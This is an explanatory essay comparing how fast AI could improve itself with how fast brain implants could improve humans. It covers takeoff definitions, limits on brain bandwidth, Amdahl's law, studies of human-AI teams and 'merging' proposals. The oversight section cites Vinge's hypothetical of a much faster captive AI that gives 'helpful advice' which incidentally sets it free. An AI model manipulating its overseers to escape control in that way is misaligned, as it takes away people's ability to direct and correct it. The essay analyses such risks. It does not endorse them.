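# Whether AI Improves Itself Faster Than It Can Improve Augmented Humans

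## Merging with AI and the two speeds being compared

Merging with AI is the idea that people could keep up with machines smarter than they are by connecting their brains to those machines. They would connect through a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Some people who hope for this expect AI to speed up the work, since a system that can do research in general can also do research on brain interfaces.

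Suppose a laboratory has an AI that works as well as a good human scientist, and asks it to design both a better version of itself and a device that makes people better thinkers. To improve itself, the AI writes code, runs experiments on computers and trains a successor. Designing the device also involves work on computers, but then a surgeon has to implant it, the tissue has to heal, and the person has to learn to use it. If AI improves itself much faster than it improves people, it may be far beyond human ability before anyone has a useful device. If the gap is small, or if AI progress stalls, people with such devices could still matter.

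### What merging would add to a brain-computer interface

Nerve cells signal with brief electrical pulses. An interface that reads from the brain detects those pulses, or the blurred sum of many of them, through electrodes on the scalp, on the surface of the brain or inside the tissue. A program called a decoder is trained to match patterns in the signal to intentions. When a paralysed woman tries to move her hand, the decoder matches the pattern to a direction, and a cursor moves on a screen. An interface can also write to the brain by passing small currents into nerve tissue, so that the person hears, sees or feels something. An interface inside the skull is called an implant. An interface's bandwidth is the useful information that passes between brain and machine each second, measured in bits per second, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question.

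A merged human is a person whose thinking happens partly in the brain and partly in an AI connected to it through an interface. Someone who moves a cursor by thought has not merged in this sense, because the computer only carries out an instruction and the thinking stays in the brain. If a merged engineer wondered whether a beam would hold, the interface would have to pick up her question, perhaps before she had put it into words, pass it to the AI, and return the answer in a form her brain could use as it uses its own memories. That last step is a long way off. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that scientists are still far from knowing the "data format" in which a brain holds beliefs and experience.

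### Self-improvement as a loop

AI self-improvement means AI doing the research that makes the next AI better, with or without human help. The British statistician I. J. Good described it as early as 1959, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine", and expected an "explosion" to follow. His famous statement of the idea is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence "would be left far behind".

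In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes AI self-improvement as a loop in which each AI builds a successor that is better at AI research and at other things. The time each round takes is the generation time, and Ord argues that modellers have neglected it even though the behaviour of the whole process depends on it. He defines the loop broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all the work, some of which have already happened. In 2022 researchers used AI to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly, and AI now helps to write the code for new AI systems.

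The speedup from a partial loop depends on how much of the work it affects. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to one chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster when its own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast as the last. If Google's products did most of its employees' work, the same 10% improvement would speed up the next one by nearly 10%. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point where a system's own work drives most of its further improvement.

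The Google example shows that AI can do a large share of one task without doing a large share of the whole loop. An AI that writes all of a laboratory's code does not shorten an experiment that has to run for three weeks. Experiments also need compute, the computing power available for training, running and testing AI. A software intelligence explosion would be accelerating progress from better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. This version of the loop depends least on the physical world, so it contrasts most sharply with surgery.

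Good's argument, though, doesn't require the thing being improved to be a machine. In the discussion under *SRG 4*, the same reading group's guide to Bostrom's pages on brain interfaces, one participant replaced "machine" with "person" and asked whether the argument still worked. The replies were mostly favourable, but included the caveat that intelligence may not be enough without the means to use it, since a wasp might outthink all other wasps and still be unable to build a simple computer. If the argument holds for both, the difference between AI and people must lie in how long each round of improvement takes and what resources it uses. What people learn by studying and practising helps them learn more, but nobody has yet rebuilt the human brain.

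### What counts as a fast or slow takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as humans to AI far more capable than them. Takeoff length, measured in calendar time, sets the deadline for brain interfaces. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days.

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one. He treated the rate of improvement as the effort going into a system divided by the difficulty of making it smarter. Around human level, he expected effort to rise, first because success attracts money and people, and later because the AI adds its own labour. He thought the difficulty would probably hold steady or fall. A good objection in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion is that developers would probably have taken the easy gains Bostrom counted on,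 such as buying more hardware or letting the AI read the whole internet, before AI reached human level. Language models support the point about reading, since they had absorbed much of the internet's text long before they could do research. The objection does not address Bostrom's argument that AI would add its own labour, although technologies often attract more effort without coming to drive their own improvement.

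Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different test in 2018, based on economic growth instead of elapsed time. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* quotes it in full. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

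Two invented histories show how to apply Christiano's test. In the first, world output is 100 at the start of 2030, 200 at the start of 2034 and 400 a year later. The takeoff is slow because output doubled over four years before it doubled in one. In the second, output rises from 100 in 2030 to only 115 in 2034, then to 230 in 2035. This takeoff is fast because no four-year doubling came before the one-year doubling.

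Christiano's "slow" takeoff is therefore much faster than Bostrom's. If output quadruples in five years, the takeoff is slow by Christiano's economic test but moderate on Bostrom's timescale. Readers who take "slow takeoff" in a forecast to mean several decades will badly overestimate the time available for implants. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge used a third pair of terms in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), where a "soft" takeoff takes years. Because these terms vary, it is safer to give the number of years.

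The economic test is also limited here because economic output can diverge from AI ability. An AI could far surpass human level in a laboratory before many firms had put it to use. The result may even depend on how AI research is valued against other intellectual work, since plausible methods give opposite answers, according to a contributor to the discussion of *a slow takeoff might still look fast*. Christiano's test is still useful for checking how unusual a forecast is. AI Impacts searched estimates of world output for anything faster than his slow takeoff and found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, but records from that period are sparse. It found no later cases. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On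 AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

### The comparison since 1993

Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) made an early case for improving people first. It listed several routes to greater-than-human intelligence, including computers that "wake up" and interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman. Vinge called the human route Intelligence Amplification and thought it was very likely "a much easier road" than pure AI. He argued that the hardest development problems are already solved in humans, so it should be easier to build on a working mind than to work out what a mind is and then build one.

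Much of his optimism rested on ordinary tools. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test of the time. He was more cautious about direct links to the brain. A link of 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims, and the electrodes might not need precise placement because people can learn to use a crude connection. Tapping the optic nerve could give about a million bits per second, but would require an enormous web of exactly placed electrodes. He thought adding a fast channel to the brain's existing ones was "vastly more intractable", and suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the electrodes. He also didn't find the human route clearly safer, because it could create a sinister elite and humans have an evolutionary history of deadly competition.

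Yudkowsky (2008) took the opposite view in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. One passage, which a blog reposted as *AI versus human intelligence enhancement* (2009), discusses an extreme form of augmentation, scanning a person into a computer neuron by neuron and then slowly upgrading the copy. The computer would have to reproduce every accident of biology that affects thought, so it would need far more computing power than the brain has. Anyone with such a machine would also have plenty of hardware for AI. Yudkowsky closed the chapter by predicting that it would be easier to build a 747 from scratch than to scale up a bird or graft jet engines onto it. He expected this but did not claim strong confidence that safe AI was easier than augmentation, and wrote that he might switch jobs if a better technique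 for augmenting humans turned up.

Vinge and Yudkowsky disagree about whether starting from a finished brain helps or hinders. Vinge assumed that AI builders would first have to work out what minds are, but they have instead trained large networks on data without such a theory. People who want to upgrade a brain have no equivalent shortcut, since they must work with the brain that exists. But this difference is little help in estimating how long an upgrade would take, and an analogy with aircraft cannot provide that estimate.

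Bostrom thought brain interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence, for reasons given in *SRG 4*. Implants carry substantial health risks, and they would have to improve on eyes, ears and hands, which already work well. The brain probably has other bottlenecks that a faster connection would not remove. Copying knowledge directly from one brain to another also looked infeasible to him, because each brain stores concepts in its own way. People can already use their eyes and hands to work with AI at a screen, so an estimate of an implant's benefit should count only what it adds to that. Comparing an implanted person with an unaided one overstates the benefit.

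Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their answer on If Anyone Builds It that engineers could in principle build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, but would not have managed it by 1908, when Ford's Model T appeared, even with a head start of two to twenty years. They also worry in a footnote that if scientists began to decode how brains represent thought, AI researchers might use the half-understood results before the biologists could finish, so progress on interfaces would speed up AI.

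Defenders of merging can accept much of this. A hybrid could combine the best of brain and machine at the time it is built, even if the machine later does nearly all the thinking. On this view, merging is a stage on the way to machine intelligence, and its value depends on how long that stage lasts.

### Three tests for keeping up

"Keeping up with AI" can mean at least three things, and writers often pass from one to another without notice.

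A merged human passes the parity test if they can match AI working alone, just as a courier on an electric bicycle passes if her parcels arrive as soon as they would by van. Good's ultraintelligent machine leaves people behind in this sense, and when Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No", they mainly mean that merged humans would not reach parity.

Under the contribution test, a human and an AI together have to do better than the AI does alone. A lawyer who corrects a term that a court would misread in a machine-translated contract passes, even though the software translates a thousand times faster. Vinge had this standard in mind when he proposed letting human-computer teams into chess tournaments, to find out whether a person could turn a strong program into "something even better". Good gave a reason to expect success when he credited the machine with greater speed and accuracy and man with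 greater imagination. Participants in the *SRG 4* discussion argued over how long the human advantage would last. One held that the pair must win because the human fills gaps that AI alone has in several areas. Another replied that most of the intelligence in such a pair would come from the AI. Both may be right at different times, because the human contributes only while those gaps remain.

The oversight test asks whether people understand AI well enough to direct it. A homeowner who cannot wire a house may still understand the electrician's plan, ask why a cable runs behind the shower, and reject it. Checking often takes less skill than doing, so people can pass this test while falling far short of parity. But differences in speed also make oversight difficult. Vinge imagined a captive mind whose masters think a million times more slowly, and concluded that over years of its own time it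 would find "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. Ord warns that self-improvement could speed up AI abilities relative to safety research and to society's capacity to understand and respond. Yudkowsky and Soares favour augmentation despite rejecting parity. In *Why would making humans smarter help?* they suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might learn skills an overseer needs, such as noticing their own rationalisations and no longer trusting clever ideas that fail.

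The answer can change with the choice of test, even if both speeds stay the same. Suppose AI and merged humans start level, and AI gains one step of ability every six months while merged humans gain one every five years. After five years, AI has gained ten steps and merged humans one, so merged humans fail the parity test. They would have had to improve ten times faster to pass. Contribution depends on whether a person one step up can still supply something that an AI ten steps up lacks, which can't be determined from the step count alone. Oversight depends on how quickly the work becomes harder to check as it becomes more advanced. Implants could therefore fail at parity and still be useful, and they could help a surgeon or a programmer without keeping humans in charge.

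### The steps of the estimate

1. Choose the test, and name the kind of work to which it applies.
2. Work out what the brain adds to a merged human under that test, and compare the implant with the same person using a screen and keyboard.
3. Estimate from growth models how fast AI improves itself: the generation time, and the gain each generation brings.
4. Check the result against measured progress in AI companies.
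5. Estimate how fast implants improve today, from one device that people can actually use to the next.
6. Estimate how far AI could shorten each stage of that work, counting surgery, healing and trials as well as design.
7. Calculate the takeoff length that brain interfaces would need. Multiply the number of device generations still missing by the shortened generation time, and subtract any years of development before takeoff begins. Three generations of four years each, with five years in hand, would need a takeoff of at least seven years.
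8. Compare that figure with the takeoff length that steps 3 and 4 support, and find out which single input would reverse the answer if it were wrong.

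## Working out what the brain adds to a merged human

A merged human would have a biological part that stays much the same and an electronic part that improves with each new generation of AI. How well the pair performs depends on how much of the work has to go through the biological part and whether a better connection would speed that part up.

### The brain's physical limits

A nerve cell has to recover after each pulse before it can send another. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the peak rate at about 200 pulses per second and compared it with the two billion cycles per second of an ordinary processor, a ratio of ten million. Most cells fire far less often, and *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives an average of a few pulses per second in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Bostrom's ratio exaggerates the difference in useful work, because one pulse can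 combine signals from thousands of other cells while a processor cycle performs one small operation. But when each step of a calculation depends on the one before, a brain can't get through more than a couple of hundred steps a second, however many cells it has. An implant can trigger pulses, but it can't make a cell recover faster.

Pulses also travel slowly. They move at about 120 metres per second in the fastest nerve fibres, and much more slowly in most of the brain's fibres. Light in an optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so it goes 250 kilometres in the time the fastest nerve pulse takes to cross a head 15 centimetres wide. An implant would not speed up the brain's own fibres, but the electronic part of a merged mind could be in another city without adding a noticeable delay.

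An adult skull holds roughly 1.4 litres. *Evolution of the human brain*, a review of what limits brain size, reports about 100 billion nerve cells and more than 100,000 kilometres of connections in that space. Bostrom calculated that a much bigger brain could still work as a unit. If a signal travelling at 120 metres per second has ten milliseconds to reach any other part and come back, the brain can be 60 centimetres across, about 80 times its present volume. With slower fibres, the maximum size would be much smaller.

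An implant avoids the skull's limit on brain size by connecting the brain to memory and compute outside the body, but the extra memory may help less than people expect. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's connections could store at most 50 terabytes, while someone who took in information at a champion's pace for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. People forget for reasons other than lack of room, but a machine could still give them exact recall, as a phone already does.

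Adding hardware would not change the brain's tempo either. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume as they evolved, while their main rhythms kept about the same frequencies. One explanation is that muscles work at similar speeds in all mammals, so brains of every size have to send commands at similar speeds. A brain that planned a thousand times faster than its body moves would need to be organised in a way that natural selection never favoured.

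Heat limits how much power an implant can use. Designers commonly try to keep brain tissue from warming by more than about 1°C, which, as a rule of thumb, allows about 40 milliwatts per square centimetre of the device's surface. A device with 10 square centimetres of surface could give off 0.4 watts. One Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, draws up to 700 watts. So the implant can record, compress and relay signals, but the AI has to run somewhere else.

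| Limit | Brain | Electronics | What an implant could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse rate | At most about 200 per second | About 2 billion cycles per second | Nothing in the brain, but long calculations can move to the machine |
| Signal speed | At most about 120 metres per second | About 200 million metres per second in optical fibre | Nothing in the brain |
| Volume | About 1.4 litres | A large building, or several | Extra memory and compute outside the skull |
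| Heat | About 20 watts for the whole brain | Up to 700 watts for one H100 | Nothing; a small implant adds its own limit of about 0.4 watts |

Of these limits, only volume gives way. The argument for merging has to rest on the connection.

### Musk's bandwidth argument

Elon Musk, a co-founder of the implant company Neuralink, has made the best-known version of that argument. Fortune (2024) reported his view that AI would get "bored" waiting for people, who communicate at a few bits per second while AI can manage terabits. He compared an AI talking to a person with a person talking to a tree.

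Musk returned to the tree comparison in an interview with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV on 23 September 2026. According to the business news site 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), he said that human communication peaks at about 100 bits per second, while computers communicate with each other at trillions. He said the difference would be a problem even if AI were friendly and willing to serve people, and that any technology that sped up human communication would improve the alignment between people and machines. 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026) reports that he also admitted present devices are still very far from the interface he wants.

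Musk's figure for people varies. CEOInterviews' *Elon Musk on AI infrastructure* quotes him putting the peak at "a few hundred bits per second", while Muskwiki's *Human–AI symbiosis* reports him saying in 2024 that the average over a day is less than one. A low average is compatible with a much higher peak. Someone who types at 10 bits per second for two hours produces 72,000 bits, or about 0.8 bits per second averaged over 24 hours. Either of Musk's figures is tiny compared with a trillion, so the choice between them hardly matters.

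The trillion is harder to defend, because it measures what a cable can carry, while the human figure measures what a person means to say. A high-definition film streams at about 5 million bits per second, according to an estimate in The New York Times (2024), but that rate doesn't measure the viewer's thinking. A fairer comparison applies the same measure to both sides. Written English carries only about one bit per character, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before, so an AI that writes 500 characters per second produces about 500 bits per second, 50 times as much as a fast typist. Running many copies raises the total, but the ratio within a single conversation is far below ten billion.

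### How much information people take in and send out

Zheng and Meister collected measurements of human performance from nearly a century of research and competition. For each activity, they asked how many alternatives a person could choose between and how quickly she chose, ignoring differences that don't affect the task, such as how hard she strikes a key. A skilled typist types 120 words a minute. At five characters a word and one bit a character, that is 10 bits per second.

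Typing could be slow because fingers are slow, so it helps to look at tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. In a solve of 12.78 seconds, then a recent world record, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds looking, which gives 12 bits per second. Turning the cube took about as long as looking at it. If the hands were the main obstacle, the turning should have taken far longer.

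Other activities gave similar results. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards is equivalent to 18 bits per second, and the record for memorising binary digits to 5. Professional players of the strategy game StarCraft reach about 10. The highest rates are for reading, at 28 to 45, and recognising objects, at 30 to 50. Speech in 17 languages averages 39 bits per second by one method, but Zheng and Meister's own method gives only 13 for listening to English, so the rate depends on how much one subtracts for the predictability of language. Musk's figure of 100 is 2 to 20 times the measured rates.

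"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" uses the term "the Musk illusion" for the feeling that thoughts rush by much faster than anyone could express them. A person could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, so she feels able to do them all at once, but in practice she does one and then another. The paper predicts that Musk would communicate through a brain implant at about 10 bits per second, and says he might as well use a telephone.

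Their explanation is that deliberate thought handles one thing at a time. When two tasks compete for attention, people delay the second until they finish the first. Chess grandmasters examine one line of play after another, although examining them all at once would be a huge advantage. Meister told Scientific American that the slowness would be less puzzling if people had a thousand parallel thoughts at 10 bits per second each. In the same article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador suggested that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) argues that working one step at a time is part of how the brain handles symbols, not a defect that engineers could remove.

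That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, since nobody has found the part of the brain that imposes the limit. Zheng and Meister themselves describe a simulated circuit of 2,000 nerve cells that reproduces much of what monkeys do in decision experiments, and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. The brain seems to have enough hardware to make many decisions in parallel, but it doesn't do so. Until someone can explain why, a forecast should treat the limit as likely to last through the first generations of implants, but shouldn't assume it is permanent.

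### Whether the channel or the thinking is the bottleneck

The main published objection to the limit concerns movement. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski accept the limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of the body, which occupies most of the nervous system's cells and carries most of its information. A woman who catches herself on an icy step makes hundreds of muscular adjustments without deciding on any of them. But Sauerbrei told The New York Times that the case for the limit on conscious tasks was "pretty airtight", and merging is supposed to help with conscious tasks such as research, planning and judgement.

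Matt Angle makes a similar concession, although he runs the implant maker Paradromics and so has a commercial interest in high-bandwidth connections. He says in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that a 1959 telephone modem running at 100 bits per second could transmit everything a person wants to do. But he calculates that even a rough description of posture, with 14 groups of joints in ten positions each and ten updates a second, takes 465 bits per second. He argues that people want to see a face and swing a golf club, and that a spoken description or a robot caddie is no substitute. He also explains that a slow message can require a fast recorder, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture of the whole number plate to read its few characters. These are good reasons to build high-capacity implants for people who are blind or paralysed, but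 they don't show that such implants would speed up anyone's reasoning.

Jiang distinguishes between the capacity of the hardware, the brain states a decoder can recognise, and what the person means to say. A word may become active in her brain because she is about to say it, has just read it, or is trying not to say it. She has to select and confirm the word before the computer can treat it as her message, and better electrodes do not make her decide faster. Prediction can make some confirmations unnecessary, as it does on a phone keyboard.

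Supporters of merging still have some reason for hope. All the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so Jiang leaves open whether plans or meanings move faster inside the head than anyone can express them. An implant might also pick up hesitation, surprise or the brain's response to an error. An AI that noticed its user's unease at the third step of a plan could stop and explain that step without waiting for her to find the words. Learning things she hadn't said might make the AI more helpful, but it would also make it harder to know what she had agreed to.

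The simplest practical estimate comes from timing the work. Typing a 90,000-word novel at 100 words a minute takes 15 hours, but writing one usually takes months or years, so even an instantaneous connection would save little more than those 15 hours. By contrast, a paralysed man who knows exactly what he wants to say but needs a minute to spell out a sentence spends most of that time getting the words out, so an implant could make him many times faster.

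The implant has to beat the mouse and keyboard a healthy user already has. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, users transferred about 5 to 6 bits per second with a mouse and less than 0.5 with Brainfingers, an interface that needs no surgery and performs worse than implants.

### The ceiling on a merged human's speed

Amdahl's law shows what a slow component does to a fast system. The computer designer Gene Amdahl used the reasoning in 1967 to explain why adding processors speeds up a program only to the extent that they can share its work. Let f be the share of a task's present duration that has to pass through the brain, and let the machine do everything else s times faster than now. The whole task then runs faster by a factor of

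speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, and the speedup approaches 1/f without ever exceeding it.

Suppose an engineering project takes 100 hours, five of which are thinking, reading and deciding that only the engineer can do, so f is 5%. If AI does the other 95 hours of work ten times faster, the project takes 9.5 + 5 = 14.5 hours, a speedup of about 7. If AI is a thousand times faster, the project takes just under 5.1 hours, a speedup of 19.6, and no further improvement in AI can raise the speedup above 20.

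Estimators often get f wrong by counting steps instead of time. If a person approves one step in a hundred but takes a day to do it, f may be well above 1%. Estimators also tend to forget the time people need to read the machine's work before approving it.

Moving work to the machine lowers f. A programmer might first write half the code herself, then only the difficult parts, then only describe the program and review the result. Eventually she might just state a goal and accept or reject what comes back. The table shows a 100-hour task at each of these stages. The last column gives how much she could type if she spent all her remaining time typing at 120 words a minute.

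| Hours that need the person | Highest possible speedup | Speedup if AI does the rest 1,000 times faster | Most she could type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 2.0 | 360,000 words |
| 20 | 5 | 5.0 | 144,000 words |
| 5 | 20 | 19.6 | 36,000 words |
| 1 | 100 | 91 | 7,200 words |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 500 | 720 words |

By the last row the pair is very fast, but the person contributes only 720 words, or two to three pages. That may still be valuable, since the person can choose a goal and rule out some ways of reaching it in that space, but can't check many details of work that once took 100 hours.

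The same arithmetic gives the value of an implant. Suppose the engineer spends one of her five hours typing, clicking and waiting for pages to load, and the other four thinking. A perfect connection would remove the one hour and raise the ceiling from 20 to 25. If, without an implant, the AI took over half of her thinking, her share would fall to three hours and the ceiling would rise to 33. If a fraction c of the human time goes on exchanging information with the computer, a perfect implant multiplies the ceiling by 1/(1 − c). It doubles the ceiling when c is one half and multiplies it by ten when c is nine tenths. Implants would therefore bring a large benefit to healthy people only if most of their working time goes on this exchange, or if implants speed up thinking itself.

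Amdahl's law limits a merged human's output much less than it limits how quickly she can respond to something new. The law describes how fast a fixed task can finish when some steps have to wait for others, but an AI can keep working while its user thinks. It can prepare for several possible answers and discard the work that her decision makes useless. She can also supervise a larger project in the same number of hours, just as the owner of a growing firm can direct more people without making more decisions a day.

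### Evidence from human-AI teams

A slow partner can still improve the result, so speed is only part of the case. To pass the contribution test, the pair has to do better than the AI alone. Many studies instead compare people using AI with people working without it, so they don't measure what the person adds to the AI.

Chess was the first field to seriously try combining people with computers. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated player in the world, played a match in León against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult computers. They drew 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the machines had cancelled out much of his advantage. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and programs. Kasparov concluded from this, in his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*,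 that a weak player with a good way of working with the machine could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player who worked with one badly.

The advantage shrank as chess engines improved and grandmasters stayed the same. Engines now play far above any human, and in top-level correspondence chess, where players may use engines, nearly all games end in draws. Draws alone don't prove that people contribute nothing, since perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw anyway. But it is now very hard to find a position where a grandmaster's opinion improves on the engine's.

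Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found the same pattern across 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs tended to gain when the human was the stronger partner and lose when the AI was. They lost ground on decisions, such as spotting fake reviews, and did better on tasks that involved creating something. Those experiments used systems far weaker than today's, so the averages are now mainly of historical interest, but the link between gains and which partner is stronger is more useful. If it holds, humans will contribute less often as AI improves.

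Studies with stronger models give it some support. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reported a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the British public. Given written medical cases directly, the language models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who talked to the same models about the same cases did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever source they liked. Some users left out important symptoms, and some failed to pick the right suggestion out of the reply. A faster connection would not have fixed either problem, because the users didn't know what was important. However, the trial overstates what the AI can do alone, because someone had already gathered the facts for the written cases, and with a real illness only the patient can report the pain.

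Trained people do better, but they don't always outperform the AI alone. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had doctors diagnose cases with a specially adapted chatbot. These doctors outperformed those who used conventional references, but did not outperform the chatbot working alone.

Self-reports are a poor guide to how much an implant or an AI has helped someone. When the evaluator METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers in early 2025, they took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgement is still a reason to measure results rather than ask users.

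None of these studies gave anyone an implant, but they show that people contribute when they know something the AI doesn't or are better than it at part of the job. Merging would have to preserve such advantages or create new ones. People who read X-rays better than AI probably won't keep that advantage for long, but a patient could know more than the AI about her own symptoms for a very long time.

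### Reasons to keep the brain involved

Brains use energy more efficiently than present computers on either of two very different estimates. They run on about 20 watts, of which some 3 watts go on computing and communication according to *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*. That paper estimates from a model that the brain operates at 79% of the greatest efficiency physics permits, which is set by Landauer's limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. *Brain activity and cognition* instead uses measurements on blowflies, whose eyes spend about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules on each bit. Landauer's limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, so the fly uses some 17 million times the minimum. The measurement deserves more trust than the model, although it comes from a fly's eye rather than a human cortex.

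The value of the brain's energy efficiency depends on what it costs to replace a person. McConaghy's *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces* treats 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion arithmetic operations a second, as the equivalent of one person, though other estimates of the brain's computing power differ from this by powers of ten. At 20 petaflops, replacing a person would take about 20 H100 chips, which would draw 14 kilowatts, 700 times what the brain uses. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, their electricity would cost $1.40 an hour, less than almost any engineer's wage. The chips cost much more than the power, but their price for a given amount of computing has been falling for decades. The brain's energy efficiency is impressive, but it gives an employer little reason to keep a person in the loop.

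The brain's parallelism is a stronger candidate for what it adds to a merged human. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, host Jim Rutt pointed out that the brain's 100 trillion connections can all be active within the same second, while graphics chips offer only a restricted kind of parallel processing. His guest, McConaghy, replied that the restricted kind suits neural networks very well and that companies were building it at enormous scale. The brain's parallelism explains how people recognise a friend in a crowd at a glance, but it helps less with deliberate thought, where billions of cells still produce one decision at a time.

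The strongest defence is that supplying goals takes very little bandwidth. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one item from a million, and at 10 bits per second a person could give them in two seconds. Ordinary language is even more efficient, because speaker and listener share a lot of background. Xie and Alanwar describe a word as an index into a codebook that both sides already hold. The five words "Make it safe for children" rule out thousands of playground designs, provided the AI understands what parents mean by safe.

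If a few words are enough to set an AI's goal, that is a good answer to the claim that slow people must become irrelevant. But it also removes much of the reason for an implant, because people can type those words. Faster communication improves alignment, as Musk claims, only when people know what they want and lack the time to express it. Often they discover what they want by looking at the alternatives, which takes reading and thought.

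The oversight test is demanding for the same reason. A person can approve a plan with one bit, but approving it with understanding requires absorbing enough to see what is wrong with it. Xie and Alanwar cite a reading speed of about 238 words a minute for non-fiction, so if an AI writes 500,000 words of analysis in a day, one person needs about 35 hours to read them. A device that placed knowledge directly in memory could remove this difficulty, but Jiang sets that possibility aside as a separate problem, and neuroscientists have yet to work out the "data format" it would require. Until they do, good summaries and trustworthy checking tools will probably help an overseer more than a higher-bandwidth connection.

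### McConaghy's path from brain to silicon

McConaghy, an AI entrepreneur, accepts that the machine part will come to dominate but thinks people should merge anyway. He calls his programme bci/acc, short for brain-computer interface accelerationism. He argues that neither slowing AI down nor confining it will work, so people need a "competitive substrate", a physical basis for thought that can improve as fast as AI does.

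McConaghy expects the change to start with ordinary products. People would send silent messages using eye-tracking or a headset, and read the replies on their glasses. Some would then want the better performance that patients with implants already had, and governments would permit it, either because they feared AI or because a smaller country had done so first. Each generation of devices would widen the link between the brain and a silicon "co-brain" with at least 100 times its storage and computing power. At first the slow connection would keep the silicon part weak, but as the connection improved, the silicon would equal the biological part and then far surpass it. Finally, he expects market forces and the danger from AI to bring about a mind that runs on silicon alone. He says it would still be the same person, just as a bicycle becomes part of its rider.

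Amdahl's law helps explain the pressure he describes. In the 100-hour project with an AI a thousand times faster, the engineer's five hours go from 5% of the total time to 98%. A rival firm that did without the engineer would finish in six minutes. Where speed decides who wins, as in financial trading or cyberattacks, few firms could keep her and stay competitive. The pressure is weaker where a customer wants a human to take responsibility, or where the law requires a doctor's signature. Competition may therefore remove the brain from some kinds of work many years before others.

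It is much less clear that the silicon mind would be the same person. In the interview with Rutt, McConaghy said he hoped that some of the intelligences of a century from now would have human minds in their history. A mind could meet that description without keeping any living person able to compete, contribute or oversee. The human contribution to it could also be small. If someone passed on her experience through deliberate communication at 10 bits per second, she would need about 100 years to transfer the 4 gigabytes that Zheng and Meister allow for a lifetime's learning. A co-brain that got most of its ability from general AI training, and only a few pages of instructions from her, would have little of her in it.

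To carry over more, an interface would have to copy what the brain stores without waiting for the person to express it. That would be partial brain emulation, which is much harder than building a wider connection. McConaghy's path therefore still depends on whether the devices can reach that level before AI without any brain attached takes over the work.

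## Estimating how fast AI improves itself from growth models

The faster AI can improve its own software, the less time people would have to connect their brains to AI. Nobody has yet run an AI laboratory without human researchers, so forecasters use an equation from economics that describes how research effort improves technology. They use it to work out whether progress would accelerate or fade once AI did all the research, and roughly how long each improvement would take.

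### More researchers against harder problems

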